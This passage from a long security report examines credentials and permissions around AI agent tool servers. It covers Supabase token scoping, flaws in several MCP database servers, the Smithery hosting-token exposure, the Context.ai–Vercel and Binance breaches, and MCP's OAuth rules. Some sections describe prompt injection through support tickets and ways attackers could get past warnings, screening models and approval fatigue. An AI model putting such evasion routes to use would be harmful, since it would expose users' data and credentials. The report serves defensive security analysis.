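In read-only mode, the server runs queries as a Postgres user that can't write, and it disables tools that make other changes, such as creating projects or deploying code. No option lets the developer choose a narrower database role, such as one that can read only the support messages.

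Like GitHub's hidden tools, these options don't narrow the credential. They are part of the address, so a thief who copies the user's token can connect without them. The finer token permissions that Supabase promised in 2025 therefore matter more than another server setting, but they took more than a year to arrive. Supabase (2026) started testing them with a small group in August 2026. At that point they didn't work with the MCP server, so anyone who needed a token for it had to create one with the full rights of their account. They became available to everyone, including for MCP, on 6 October.

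According to Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens*, tokens created in the dashboard are now limited by default to chosen projects and permissions. Users can still create full-access tokens, which also cover projects they create or join later. The new permissions don't restrict access within a database, so a token that may run queries in the shop's project isn't limited to the messages table. Supabase had also planned data-level permissions. Without them, the shop needs a separate database role to protect its 300 tokens.

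Since August 2026, Supabase has also let companies on its larger plans connect employees to Claude through the company's sign-in service. Supabase (2026) says that each query runs with the employee's existing Supabase role. This keeps a junior employee's agent from working with an owner's rights, but it wouldn't have prevented the ticket attack, because the developer in the demonstration was already allowed to query the whole database.

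Supabase's *Migrating to publishable and secret API keys* says that the company will begin to retire the old service_role keys in early 2027. However, the new secret keys use the same role and are exempt from the same policies.

### Smaller damage or fewer attacks

Some of Supabase's recommendations limit what a misled agent can reach, while others only make the attack less likely to succeed. A company should rely on the first kind, because an attacker can keep sending tickets until one works.

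| Measure | What it reduces | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Test data instead of live data | Blast radius | Misuse the agent's other tools |
| Database role with access to the needed tables only | Blast radius | Read those tables |
| Limit to one project | Blast radius | Reach everything in that project |
| Token with limited permissions | Blast radius, even if someone steals the token | Use whatever the token allows |
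| Read-only mode | Blast radius for changes | Read everything and send it out through another tool |
| Fewer groups of tools | Blast radius, if the removed tools can do harm | Query every table, if the database tools stay on |
| A person approves each call | Likelihood | Wait for a tired user to approve a bad one |
| Warnings around query results | Likelihood | Write text that the model follows anyway |
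| A model that screens for dangerous text | Likelihood | Phrase the text so that it passes |

Of the three measures that affect only likelihood, approval deserves the most trust, because a careful person can refuse a query on the tokens table even after the model has been fooled. But Supabase warns that users tire of approving calls and that the dangerous part of a call may be off screen.

For companies that run the language model themselves, Supabase suggests a design called CaMeL, which uses two models. One reads untrusted text but has no tools, and the other decides which tools to use without reading that text. In the ticket attack, the planted instructions would have reached only the first model.

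Supabase advises against giving customers its main server, which works with a developer's permissions. Companies that want to offer their customers an agent can instead use a separate Supabase server, which connects users through the same web interface that the app uses, where row-level security applies. Maya's agent could then read only Maya's six messages, even if a planted instruction told it to read others.

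### When the server's own checks fail

Supabase enforces read-only mode in the database, which blocks any write. Some other servers instead check each query before passing it to the database. These checks failed in two of the three database servers in which Akamai found flaws.

The Apache Doris server had the most elaborate protection of the three. It verified each caller's signed token, assigned one of four clearance levels and checked the query before running it. But it checked only the first part of the text it sent to the database, so commands added through an unchecked input got past. The flaw affected versions up to 0.6, and Apache fixed it about a month after Akamai reported it.

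StarTree makes the server for Apache Pinot, another analytics database. When the server accepted connections over a network, it didn't require callers to sign in. It only checked whether a query began with the command for reading data, so any caller who could reach the server could read any table. Akamai warns that this could lead to a full takeover of the database, though its detailed account mainly covers reading data. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0.

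StarTree added optional sign-in two weeks after Akamai contacted it. According to Akamai, the weak query check remained, so a signed-in caller could still exploit it. A company that leaves sign-in off gets no benefit from the update.

The third flaw was in a server for Alibaba RDS, a service for managing databases. Anyone who could connect to the server could use one of its tools, without signing in, to search a stored index that describes the database's tables. The index can contain table names and structure, which would help an attacker decide what to look for, but Akamai doesn't report that it exposed customers' rows. Alibaba declined to fix the flaw, and Akamai reported it to the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and companies disclose security flaws.

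Restricting the server's database account would have limited the damage at Doris and Pinot, but it wouldn't have prevented this leak, because the tool answered from the index, not the database. An inventory of the server's permissions that lists only the database would miss the copy in the index.

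## Smithery: one hosting token for 3,243 apps

A narrow database role limits what anyone can do with a server's key, but the key still passes through the machine that runs the server, which often belongs to someone else. Smithery, a catalogue of MCP servers, also ran many of the listed servers in its own cloud account. In June 2025 a flaw in its system let a single publisher gain control of thousands of these servers.

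### Who runs the server

The code, the machine and the credentials can each be in different hands, depending on where a server runs.

| Hosting model | Who writes the code | Who controls the machine | Who holds the credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Often an outside developer | The user | The user, on the same machine |
| Self-hosted | The company or an outside developer | The company, often in a rented cloud account | The company |
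| Run by the service provider, as at Sentry | The provider | The provider | The user grants access, and the provider can revoke it |
| Run by a third-party host, as at Smithery | Any publisher | The host, usually on a cloud provider's machines | The user owns them, but the host's machines handle them |

Local servers spread the risk, because a thief has to break into one laptop at a time, but each laptop may be an easy target. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes long-term API keys that MCP software left unencrypted on users' machines, often in files that any account on the computer could read. Its examples include official servers for GitLab, Postgres and Google Maps.

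A company that hosts its own server has to maintain it, but can read the logs and shut the server down. When the service provider runs the server, the customer trusts no new company with the data. Sentry, for example, already stores the error reports that its server returns. A third-party host adds at least one company that otherwise has no role in the service.

Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* separates servers that hold a fixed credential from those that receive one from the client, and describes the second method as safer in theory if developers implement it correctly. Smithery's hosted servers could use the second method. According to its May 2025 documentation, Smithery passed each user's settings to the server in the web address of every request. Those settings could include an API key, so the key reached the host's machine each time the user's agent made a call.

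In April 2025, Smithery advertised that people could call hosted servers without installing anything or being "concerned about security". It also ranked those servers higher in its search results. Users of hosted servers avoided running a stranger's code on their own laptops, but they depended on Smithery's security instead.

Later that month, Smithery and the security company Invariant Labs announced that they would scan every listed server and publish the results on that server's page (*Registry-level MCP security*, 2025). The scanner looked for problems in tool descriptions but did not examine the system on which Smithery built and ran the servers. Researchers found the flaw in that system less than seven weeks later.

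### From the build machine to the hosting account

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, found the flaw while studying Smithery's hosted servers for another project. Publishers who wanted a server hosted gave Smithery a GitHub repository with the code and a settings file. A Smithery build machine then turned the code into a container image, a package with a program and everything it needs to run. Because publishers wrote some of the build instructions, Smithery was running strangers' instructions on its own machine.

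The build process should have confined each publisher to their own project, but it failed to check one of the settings, so GitGuardian's test project could copy files from outside its folder. The researchers couldn't copy the whole disk, but they could copy the home folder of the account that ran the builds. It contained a token for Fly.io, the cloud company that hosted Smithery's servers.

The build machine needed a token to upload finished images to Fly.io's image store, but its token allowed much more than that. The researchers used it to list the apps in Smithery's organisation at Fly.io, where an app is a deployed program with one or more machines. There were 3,243, mostly hosted MCP servers, along with parts of Smithery's own service. The researchers then ran a harmless command with full administrator rights on one of the machines.

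### One kind of credential for two jobs

GitGuardian explains that Fly.io uses the same kind of token for its image store and for the service that controls machines. Only a token's permissions determine which of the two it can be used for. If the image store had used a separate kind of credential, a stolen one would have been useless for controlling machines. Instead, whoever creates the token has to remember to restrict it. A token with too many permissions uploads images just as well as a restricted one, so normal use doesn't reveal the mistake.

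Fly.io's customers had noticed this problem earlier. In the forum thread *Limit the permissions of a token*, a user asked for a token that could only upload images and was told that tokens had the same permissions as the person who created them. Fly.io later introduced tokens limited to one app, and then tokens limited to one organisation. Its announcement of the organisation-wide tokens, *Org Scoped Tokens*, lists running users' programs as one use for them. Smithery ran users' programs, so some part of its system probably did need such a token, but the build machine didn't.

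As of July 2026, Fly.io still offered no ready-made token that covers only images. Its documentation page *Access tokens* lists tokens for a whole organisation, with full or read-only access, and tokens for a single app, including some that permit only remote login or running commands. Fly.io advises customers to choose the narrowest scope and shortest lifetime that will work, but a token lasts 20 years if its creator sets no expiry date.

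Fly.io's tokens are macaroons, which a customer can restrict further without asking Fly.io. The token that GitGuardian found has the format of a macaroon, so Smithery could probably have restricted it before putting it on the build machine. In *Operationalizing Macaroons*, a post from March 2025, a Fly.io engineer admits that "users don't really take advantage of token features".

The forum shows some of the reasons. A reply in *Example of token attenuation* warns that Fly.io's command-line program works badly with tightly restricted tokens because it does more than the user asked. For example, it may add a website certificate and then report an error because the token doesn't let it read the app's details. In early 2026 the developer who started *How to create attenuated token with practical validity longer than 10½ min* was convinced that a narrowed token expired within minutes. Another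 user found that the command for inspecting the token had probably been showing a different token.

Fly.io's developers knew that builds were a weak point. By June 2024 they had proposed in *Attenuate tokens for remote builds* that Fly.io's command-line program send only tokens with the minimum permissions to build machines and the image store.

### How far a thief could have gone

GitGuardian tested the early steps of an attack and inferred most of the later ones.

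| Step | What the researchers showed | What they inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Build machine | They copied files and a token | Nothing further |
| Hosting account | They listed 3,243 apps | Nothing further |
| Hosted servers | They ran a command on one as administrator | They could do the same on all the others and on part of Smithery's own systems |
| Users' API keys | They captured one key in the traffic to one server | An attacker could collect the keys of thousands of customers |
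| Services behind the keys | Nothing | The keys would open hundreds of services |

The inference about the other hosted servers is strong because the same token covered the whole organisation. The number of keys is much less certain. The 3,243 apps include Smithery's own systems and possibly servers that nobody used. Some servers, such as one that searches public documentation, may need no key, while others may receive keys from hundreds of people. GitGuardian doesn't say whether the Brave search key it captured belonged to a customer or came from its own test.

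Because users' keys arrived with their requests, attackers who listened to the traffic would get only the keys of people who used a server while they were listening. If 300 of the servers each received keys from ten different users in a day, an attacker listening to all 300 would collect 3,000 keys that day. Modest use would therefore be enough to reach GitGuardian's "thousands", although nobody measured the actual traffic.

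The damage at the last step depends on what each key allows. A thief with a search key can run searches at the owner's expense, while a thief with the key to a company's customer database may be able to read every record in it. GitGuardian says most servers use static keys like these. It also compares the risk with the 2025 breach of Salesloft, a sales software company, in which attackers used OAuth tokens that the company held for many customers.

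An attacker could also have planted instructions in the hosted servers' replies, a possibility that GitGuardian raises but did not test.

### Disclosure and repair

GitGuardian discovered the flaw on 10 June 2025 and reported it to Smithery on 13 June, once it could demonstrate the whole attack. Smithery acknowledged the report the same day. It replaced the token and released a partial fix on 14 June, then completed the repair on 15 June. GitGuardian published its account on 15 October.

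GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and *Smithery.ai fixes path traversal flaw that exposed 3,000 MCP servers* (French, 2025) also reports no sign of an attack. This is reassuring but hard to weigh, because GitGuardian doesn't explain how long the flaw had existed or which logs anyone checked. Customers would have had little chance of noticing, because a service can't easily tell a copied key from the original. Fly.io would have had a better chance because it permanently keeps a record of token operations, according to *Operationalizing Macaroons*. That record might have shown whether anyone else had used Smithery's token to control machines.

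Replacing that token closed the route into the servers but wouldn't have cancelled any customer keys an attacker had already copied. Only the customers or the services that issued the keys could cancel them. GitGuardian's timeline includes no warning to customers before October, four months after the repair.

### If the token had only stored images

If the stolen token could only have uploaded and downloaded images, the same flaw in the build process would not have exposed customer keys right away, because the thief couldn't have run commands on the 3,243 apps or listened to their traffic.

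The thief could still download other publishers' images, which might contain private code or a secret that a publisher carelessly included. The thief could also replace an image with a malicious one, which would run the next time Smithery deployed that server. Smithery could keep the replacement from running by pinning each server to the hash of its finished image.

A token limited to the app being built would have been safer still, and Fly.io already offered such tokens. Each hosted server appears to have had its own app, so a malicious publisher would mainly have gained control of their own server. According to *Access tokens*, app tokens can also use some organisation-wide features, such as managing tunnels into the private network, so the protection isn't complete. Smithery would also have needed to create a new token for each build and let it expire soon afterwards, which a hosting company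 can automate.

Customers had no control over Smithery's token, but they could reduce their own risk by giving the hosted server a separate key with limited permissions and an expiry date, as the billing team does in the orders-query example.

### Who hosts Smithery's servers now

Smithery has since changed its owner and its approach to hosting. In August 2026 Arcade, which sells software for running companies' AI agents, announced that it had acquired Smithery. That month Smithery's documentation told publishers to bring their own hosting and said that its gateway would forward calls to their servers. xmcp's *Smithery*, a guide for users of a toolkit for building MCP servers, says that Smithery is not a hosting provider. However, Smithery's *Publish a server* still listed hosted servers as an option in July. A company therefore can't tell where a server runs just from the fact that Smithery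 lists it.

Moving the code elsewhere doesn't necessarily remove users' secrets from Smithery. According to AI Engineer's *AI agent integrations and MCP infrastructure*, Smithery can store users' credentials in an encrypted vault, sign in to services for them and renew their tokens. The vault is "write-only", which presumably means users can't read a saved credential back. Smithery's software must still be able to use the credentials, so an attacker who controlled that software might be able to as well.

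Companies can also use Arcade's tools without using its machines. In November 2026 Arcade introduced a product that deploys a company's own MCP servers in the company's own environment, according to *Arcade Deploy Gives Custom MCP Servers a Path Through Security Review* (2026). The company hosts the servers itself using Arcade's software, so it becomes responsible for the machine again.

### What to record about a hosted server

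A company's inventory needs to record more about a server on somebody else's machine than about one in the company's own cloud. The company can't see the host's tokens, and the server may have no account of its own in the company's systems. The server's entry therefore needs to name the host and list every secret that passes through it.

In an invented example, 12 people on a support team use a hosted server called ticket-helper to search and update the company's help desk. Each has pasted a personal API key into the host's settings page.

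| Field | Incomplete entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Host | "Remote" | Name of the hosting company, its cloud provider and its security contact |
| Code | ticket-helper | ticket-helper 2.1, from an outside publisher |
| Owner | Support team | Support team lead, who receives the host's security notices |
| Identity | None | 12 personal help-desk keys, one per user, no end date |
| Handling of secrets | Not recorded | The host stores the keys and uses them for each call |
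| Permissions | Not recorded | Each key can read and change all 40,000 tickets |
| Last use | Yesterday | Yesterday; seven of the 12 users active this month |

When the host reports a break-in, the team lead can have all 12 keys replaced the same day and ask the help desk's administrator to check for unusual activity. With the incomplete entry, the company would first have to find out who had used the server and which keys they had given it.

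The way the host handles secrets determines which keys are at risk. If it only receives a key with each call, as Smithery's servers did in 2025, an attacker who listened for a week would get the keys of the people who used the server that week. If it stores keys, all 12 may be exposed, including five whose owners haven't used the server this month and which should have been revoked before the break-in.

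## Vercel and Binance: from one AI tool to other accounts

The support team in the ticket-helper example knew that it had given its keys to an outside host, but a tool that only one employee knows about can expose a company just as badly. In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and apps for other businesses, traced a break-in to an AI product that an employee had connected to a work account. Six months later, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after using one of its internal AI tools to reach engineers' computers.

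Neither case is known to have involved an MCP server. The product at Vercel was a web application that received its access through OAuth, and Binance has not explained how its tool connects to other systems. But a tool server that stores users' tokens or can reach staff computers would expose a company to the same risk.

### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

Context.ai released its AI Office Suite in June 2025, and anyone could sign up. The suite's AI agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and users could also let them act in other applications. Context.ai described the breach in a statement of 19 April, *Security Update* (2026), and Vercel (2026) described it in a bulletin that it revised as it learned more. Together, the statement and the bulletin describe five steps.

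1. In March 2026 Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment, the rented cloud account where the product ran, and stopped the access.
2. The intruder had "likely" also taken OAuth tokens belonging to some of the product's users. Context.ai realised this only in April, partly from information that Vercel supplied.
3. At least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. According to Context.ai, the attacker appears to have used a stolen token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, which provides services such as email and shared documents.
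4. Vercel says the attacker took over the employee's Workspace account and, through it, the employee's account at Vercel.
5. From there the attacker moved through Vercel's internal systems, then listed and decrypted customers' settings that weren't marked as sensitive.

The fourth step is the least explained. The stolen token wouldn't have contained the employee's password. If its permissions covered email, the attacker might have read messages that help someone sign in elsewhere, but Vercel doesn't say whether this happened.

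An app keeps its users' tokens on its own servers (Agarwal, 2026, *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You*), and using one requires no further sign-in. Yagub Rahimov, chief executive of Polygraf AI, told SecurityBrief UK that the attacker therefore didn't need to get past multi-factor authentication, the extra check at login. Vercel's advice that customers switch on this check is sensible for their own logins, but the check wouldn't stop a thief who holds a valid token.

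The settings in the last step are called environment variables. Vercel's customers use them to store things like API keys and database passwords for their apps. A customer could mark a value as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading it back later. Vercel encrypted the other values too, but its systems could decrypt them, so encryption didn't protect them from an attacker inside those systems.

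Suppose a shop keeps 12 settings at Vercel and has marked three as sensitive. The attacker can read the other nine. Four are harmless, such as the shop's language and time zone, but five are keys to outside services. The shop has to replace all five because they work from anywhere. Vercel warns that deleting a project or even a whole account doesn't help, since those services will still accept the keys. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls the incident a double supply chain attack because the attacker went through Context.ai to reach Vercel and through Vercel to reach its customers.

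Vercel first reported a "limited subset" of affected customers and later found a small number of additional accounts, but its bulletin gives no total. Vercel also found a few customer accounts with signs of a separate compromise that didn't appear to have started on its systems. The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026) reports that a seller using the name ShinyHunters claimed responsibility and asked $2 million for the data, though the price is weak evidence of how much data the seller had.

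The damage could have spread much further if the attacker had altered the packages Vercel publishes on npm. Vercel checked them with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket, and found no tampering. Vercel declared the incident closed on 16 October, almost six months after disclosing it.

### When the breach began

Published accounts of when the intrusion began differ by more than a year and a half. Trend Micro first dated it to around June 2024. A later version of its analysis traces the intrusion to an infection at Context.ai in about February 2026 with Lumma Stealer, malware that steals saved credentials.

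The later date fits Context.ai's account much better. The company released the AI Office Suite in June 2025, so nobody could have stolen its users' tokens a year earlier. An infection in February and a discovery in March would also leave a plausible few weeks for the theft.

Neither company's statement gives the date the attacker first entered Vercel's systems, which makes it hard to work out how long the exposure lasted. Context.ai shut down the product's AWS environment after finding the intruder in March, but turning off an app's servers doesn't by itself revoke the access users gave it to their Google accounts. An attacker who has copied a token, and whatever else the app uses to identify itself, may be able to keep using the token after the shutdown.

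### A supplier that Vercel had never hired

Context.ai says that Vercel "is not a Context customer". If so, Vercel had no contract, invoice or security questionnaire that would have put the product on its list of suppliers. Context.ai had an interest in saying this, and it also blamed Vercel's OAuth settings for letting an employee grant such broad permissions. But Vercel's own description, that an employee used a third-party AI tool, is consistent with Context.ai's claim.

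Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* argues that the attackers exploited a gap in how companies define a supplier, not a failure in how they buy from one. Purchasing departments look for companies that receive money, but the greater danger here was the access that the AI Office Suite received, which the employee could grant with a click.

The missing relationship also affected who got a warning. After the March intrusion, Context.ai told one customer that it had identified as affected. It didn't yet know about the tokens. Even if it had, it might have had no security contact to warn at an employer, because a consumer product's records may list only an employee's email address.

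The inventory fields from the invented report server can describe this grant too. The entry below uses only what the two companies have published.

| Field | AI Office Suite at Vercel |
|---|---|
| Server | A consumer web product, not a documented MCP server |
| Connecting agents | Context.ai's own agents |
| Owner | No one named in either statement |
| Host | Context.ai's AWS environment |
| Identity | OAuth token for an employee's work account |
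| Permissions | "Allow All"; neither company lists the individual scopes |
| Last use | Not published |

The employee knew about the product but may not have known how much it could access. Vercel's Google Workspace administrator could have seen the grant and cancelled it, but had no obvious reason to look for this app. A workable rule would make the employee's team responsible for explaining why it needs an app, and the administrator responsible for what the app may access.

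### Finding and limiting employees' grants

Many of the searches Microsoft describes for shadow servers would probably have missed this connection. The agents ran and could use the token on Context.ai's machines, so a laptop scan would have found no running server, and the calls to Google wouldn't have passed through a company gateway. The record useful for finding the connection is at the service that issued the token.

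Google Workspace administrators can see which outside apps employees have connected. Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's app and urged other administrators to check for it, because the breach may have affected hundreds of users across many organisations. BeyondMachines' *Vercel Discloses Internal System Breach Following Third-Party OAuth Compromise* advises filtering the list in the Google Admin console by that identifier and revoking access if the app appears. Administrators should then replace any secrets the app could have exposed.

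Revoking the grant doesn't undo what a thief has already done with it. A thief who has taken over the account may have an open session or have connected another app. The administrator should therefore end the account's sessions, review its other grants and check which other systems accept the same sign-in. At Vercel, that last check would have led to the employee's Vercel account.

After an announcement like Vercel's, it helps to look up the app involved. To prevent another case, the administrator has to review the whole list of apps and then change what employees can approve themselves. Google Workspace lets an administrator block individual apps, restrict which Google data they can use, and decide how to treat unreviewed apps.

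In an invented example, a company with 300 employees finds 140 connected apps. Employees use 100 of them only to sign in with Google, so those apps receive little more than a name and an email address. The other 40 can read mail or files. The company recognises 25 of those 40 and asks the employees who connected the remaining 15 why they need them. Nine are no longer in use, so the administrator revokes their access the same day. The company assigns an owner to each of the other six and reviews them.

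The company then changes its default so that employees can still sign in to any app with their Google account, but apps need approval before they can access mail or files. The administrator then reviews a few requests a month instead of investigating 140 apps.

One of the six apps makes slides for Nadia, a recruiter. She had accepted every permission it requested, so a thief with its token could read 30,000 emails and 4,000 files, including job applications. The app needs only the five files Nadia picks for it. If it supports a permission for only those files, the company can keep the app and limit a thief to the same five. Otherwise, the company has to decide whether the slides are worth the risk.

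Under a strict default, employees who wait two weeks for an answer may upload the files to a personal account, where the administrator can't see or revoke anything. The company has to approve harmless requests quickly if it wants people to use the approval process.

### Salesloft, 2025: tokens for hundreds of companies

The closest precedent is the Salesloft breach, which GitGuardian compared with the Smithery flaw. Attackers stole OAuth tokens connected with Drift, Salesloft's chat product. Rahimov, an outside executive, told SecurityBrief UK that they used these trusted connections to move into "hundreds of customer environments". His figure indicates the scale but is not an exact count.

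Each token gave its holder the same access to a customer's systems that the customer had granted Drift. One break-in at the company that held the tokens was enough to expose those systems, as it would have been at Smithery.

Unlike Context.ai's victims, Salesloft's were customers, so many of them presumably had a contract with it and had listed it as a supplier. That didn't protect their tokens. A company can use its supplier list to find whom to call after a theft, and it can use the approval process to reduce a supplier's permissions beforehand. But a company that approves a supplier and then grants everything it asks for is no better protected than Vercel was.

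### Binance: from a job interview to the wallets

The Binance theft started on employees' computers. Binance published its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, on 30 October 2026, the day after the theft. The company attributed the theft to an engineer's compromised laptop and reported no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. Its longer preliminary report, published on 3 November, described a campaign that had begun in June.

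That month, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered installer for an AI coding tool after finding it through a search engine. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then, the attackers had learned about the engineer's role and colleagues, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026).

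In September they approached a different engineer through a genuine recruitment site. The Free Press Journal's *How Did Binance Get Hacked?* describes two rounds of interviews, one of them a live video call. The supposed chief executive of an invented company then told the engineer to download a test assignment onto a work computer. The assignment contained malware that Binance's security software didn't detect.

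On 20 October the attackers used this computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two other engineers' devices. On one device they found a permission to deploy containers, which let its holder start new programs inside Binance's systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to start a container and run a malicious script from it.

The script gave them access to the service that signs transactions to authorise transfers out of Binance's wallets. They could steal the money without copying a private key because they only needed the signing service to accept their requests.

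Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that the attackers took 233.46 million units of the currency XRP from five wallets within four minutes. They then took other currencies, including about 18,270 bitcoins, according to Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack*. Binance put the total at about $6.34 billion. By 3 November it had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, leaving roughly $3.5 billion beyond its reach.

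The theft continued after Binance stopped withdrawals because the attackers had also used an Ethereum feature that lets an account give a program part of its authority. Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that this authority was recorded on the blockchain, outside the withdrawal system that Binance had switched off. Binance splits control of its wallet keys among several parties, so no single key could cancel the authority at once. The company needed a special procedure, which it finished about four hours after the first transfers. An attacker with a short-lived credential can thus create a longer-lasting permission that remains after the compromised tool or account is shut down.

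The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. North Korea denies it.

Press summaries differ on whose computers the attackers controlled. Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026) says the AI tool helped them reach the wallet engineer from June and another member of the same team. The attackers then launched the theft from the colleague's computer with the June engineer's credentials. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* also identifies the June engineer as one of the two, while The Block calls them only "other" engineers.

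If the first version is right, Binance's response in June removed the infection and the old credentials, but four months later the same person again held credentials that could help drain the wallets, because replacing a credential doesn't reduce the permissions that come with a job.

### What Binance has not published

The most important missing fact is what the AI tool was allowed to do. Binance hasn't named the tool, and the published accounts don't say whether it was an agent that could act or an assistant that mainly answered questions. They also omit which identity it used, which systems it could reach and whether a person had to approve its actions. Mynavi News notes that the preliminary report doesn't explain which of the tool's functions the attackers abused.

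ITPro writes that the attackers exploited a "flaw" in the tool, but the other reports mention no flaw, and the attackers may not have needed one. Several explanations fit the published facts, and each would require a different fix.

| Possible explanation | How it could lead to other engineers' computers | What would have limited it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool had its own broad account | Anyone who could use the tool could use that account's access | On-behalf-of access, or a narrower account |
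| The tool acted with the engineer's permissions | The engineer could already reach colleagues' systems | Fewer permissions for the engineer |
| Colleagues trusted what the tool gave them | The attackers could have passed harmful content through it | Checks on shared content, and approval before running it |
| The tool had a security flaw | The attackers could have gone beyond its normal functions | A repair, and confinement of the tool |

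No published evidence strongly favours one of these. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reports that Binance rebuilt its internal AI tools and their access controls afterwards. This might mean the controls had been too loose, but either way a company would be wise to rebuild any tool that attackers had used.

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the AI tool was the only new element in the attack, and that the rest used older methods, including an "over-broad deployment permission". Segal was commenting from outside the investigation, but the criticism of the permission is reasonable because, whatever its holder needed it for, it helped the attackers reach the service that moves customers' money.

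Binance also hasn't said how long the deployment permission was valid, whether starting a container normally needed a second person's approval, or what limits the signing service placed on transfers. It has said it will keep some security measures private. Outside firms are auditing its systems, but according to Financial Watch's *Binance CEO Teng Apologises for $6.3 Billion October Hack* (2026), the company hadn't said when they would finish.

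Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, was more direct than the report, calling the theft preventable and saying the team had become "a bit complacent" (The National, *Binance founder suggests security complacency before $6.3bn hack*, 2026). He also said the attackers might have targeted 1,000 or more employees. With that many attempts, a company has to assume that someone will eventually open a malicious file, and limit what the attackers can do from that person's computer.

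### The accounts that set the loss

At Vercel, an employee gave an AI product access, and a thief stole that access from the product's supplier. The Binance attackers first infected a computer, then used the AI tool to reach other accounts. In both cases, the largest losses came from accounts the attackers reached after the AI tool.

| | Vercel | Binance |
|---|---|---|
| First access | OAuth token held by an outside AI product | Engineer's computer, infected through a fake job test |
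| Part played by the AI tool | Held the token that the thief stole | Helped the attackers control two more computers |
| Next accounts | Employee's Workspace and Vercel accounts | Two engineers' devices, credentials and deployment permission |
| What the attackers finally reached | Customers' readable settings | Transaction-signing service |
| Published loss | No total number of customers | About $6.34 billion, of which $2.85 billion frozen or intercepted |

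A narrower OAuth grant might have stopped the Vercel attack at its third step. Even with "Allow All", if the employee's Workspace account hadn't led to internal systems, the attacker would have got only what that one account held. The number of customers affected depended on what the attacker could decrypt from inside Vercel, which the consent screen didn't show.

An inventory that records only a tool's own permissions would therefore have understated the risk. For the AI Office Suite, it would have listed the employee's Google data. A reviewer also needs to check which other systems accept that Google account as a login and what those systems allow. The reviewer needs to make a similar check for a local tool server that can only read a calendar but runs on an engineer's laptop that holds a deployment token.

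Companies can't trace every route through every tool, so it makes sense to work backwards from the systems that could cause the greatest loss. Binance could start with its signing service and list every account that can start a program with access to it. If five engineers hold a permanent deployment permission, an attacker needs to compromise only one of their computers. An idle laptop would have no permission to steal if each one were created only after somebody approved a particular deployment and expired after 30 minutes.

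The person who approves a request should work on a different team from the person who makes it. The Binance attackers controlled the computers of two wallet engineers, so if one engineer had been able to approve the other's request, the attackers might have both made and approved it.

A limit on the signing service would cap losses even when these checks fail. Suppose the service refused to send more than $100 million an hour unless a separate team confirmed the transfer from devices that the wallet engineers couldn't control. An attacker with four hours could then take at most $400 million. The limit would also have to cover requests to give another program authority over a wallet, because attackers could otherwise use that program to move money without asking the service again.

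## The MCP authorization rules and how far servers follow them

An employee at Vercel gave an outside product broad access to a work account by clicking on an OAuth consent screen. MCP also uses OAuth when someone connects an AI application to a remote tool server. MCP's authorization rules specify what the application, the server and the sign-in service must each check. The project has tightened these rules several times, but many public servers don't follow them.

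### Five versions in 20 months

The first version of the MCP specification, dated 5 November 2024, did not require authentication. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to MCP's origins as a way to connect programs on one machine.

According to Model Context Protocol, its March 2025 revision added authorization rules based on OAuth 2.1, a draft update that drops some of OAuth's less secure options. The revision also introduced labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive. The server's author writes these labels, so they don't protect anyone from a dishonest author.

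Under the March rules, a tool server had to sign users in and issue tokens itself. Parecki (2025), who works on identity standards at the sign-in company Okta, explains that the project moved both jobs to a separate authorization server in June 2025. The tool server now only has to check tokens, so a company can use the sign-in service it already has. In the same revision, Model Context Protocol began requiring clients to name the server each token is for, to keep malicious servers from obtaining access tokens.

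The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol changed the recommended way for an application to identify itself to an authorization server that has never seen it before. Previously, the application could register itself on the spot through dynamic client registration. The revision recommended client ID metadata documents instead. The developer publishes a description of the application at a web address, which serves as the application's identifier. The revision also let servers request further scopes only when a user needs them.

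The fifth version came out on 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of sessions, which had linked a series of calls from one client. If a response names the authorization server that sent it, clients must now check that they contacted that server. They also can't reuse credentials from one authorization server with another. The project deprecated dynamic client registration but will keep it working for at least a year. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that OAuth systems have used these refinements for years, so they aren't fundamentally new authorization concepts.

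### From a refused request to a token

In a hypothetical example, a lawyer named Omar asks a desktop assistant to find a contract in his firm's document store. The store is a remote Model Context Protocol (MCP) server that the assistant has never contacted. It holds 8,000 contracts, of which Omar may read 500. Under MCP's current rules, the exchange goes as follows.

1. The assistant asks for the contract without a token. The store refuses and points to a short description of itself. It should also name the scope that the request needs, here permission to read.
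2. The description names the authorization server that the store trusts, in this case the firm's sign-in service. The assistant looks up that service's addresses and features.
3. The assistant identifies itself, preferably with the address of its metadata document.
4. The assistant opens a browser window, where Omar signs in and approves read access. The assistant's request names the document store as the server that the token is for.
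5. The sign-in service sends the browser back to the assistant with a temporary code. If the answer names its sender, the assistant checks that it is the service it contacted.
6. The assistant trades the code for an access token. To show that it started the exchange, it presents a one-time secret, a safeguard called PKCE.
7. The assistant repeats its first request with the token and sends the token with every later request. The store checks that the token is valid, names the store and covers reading.

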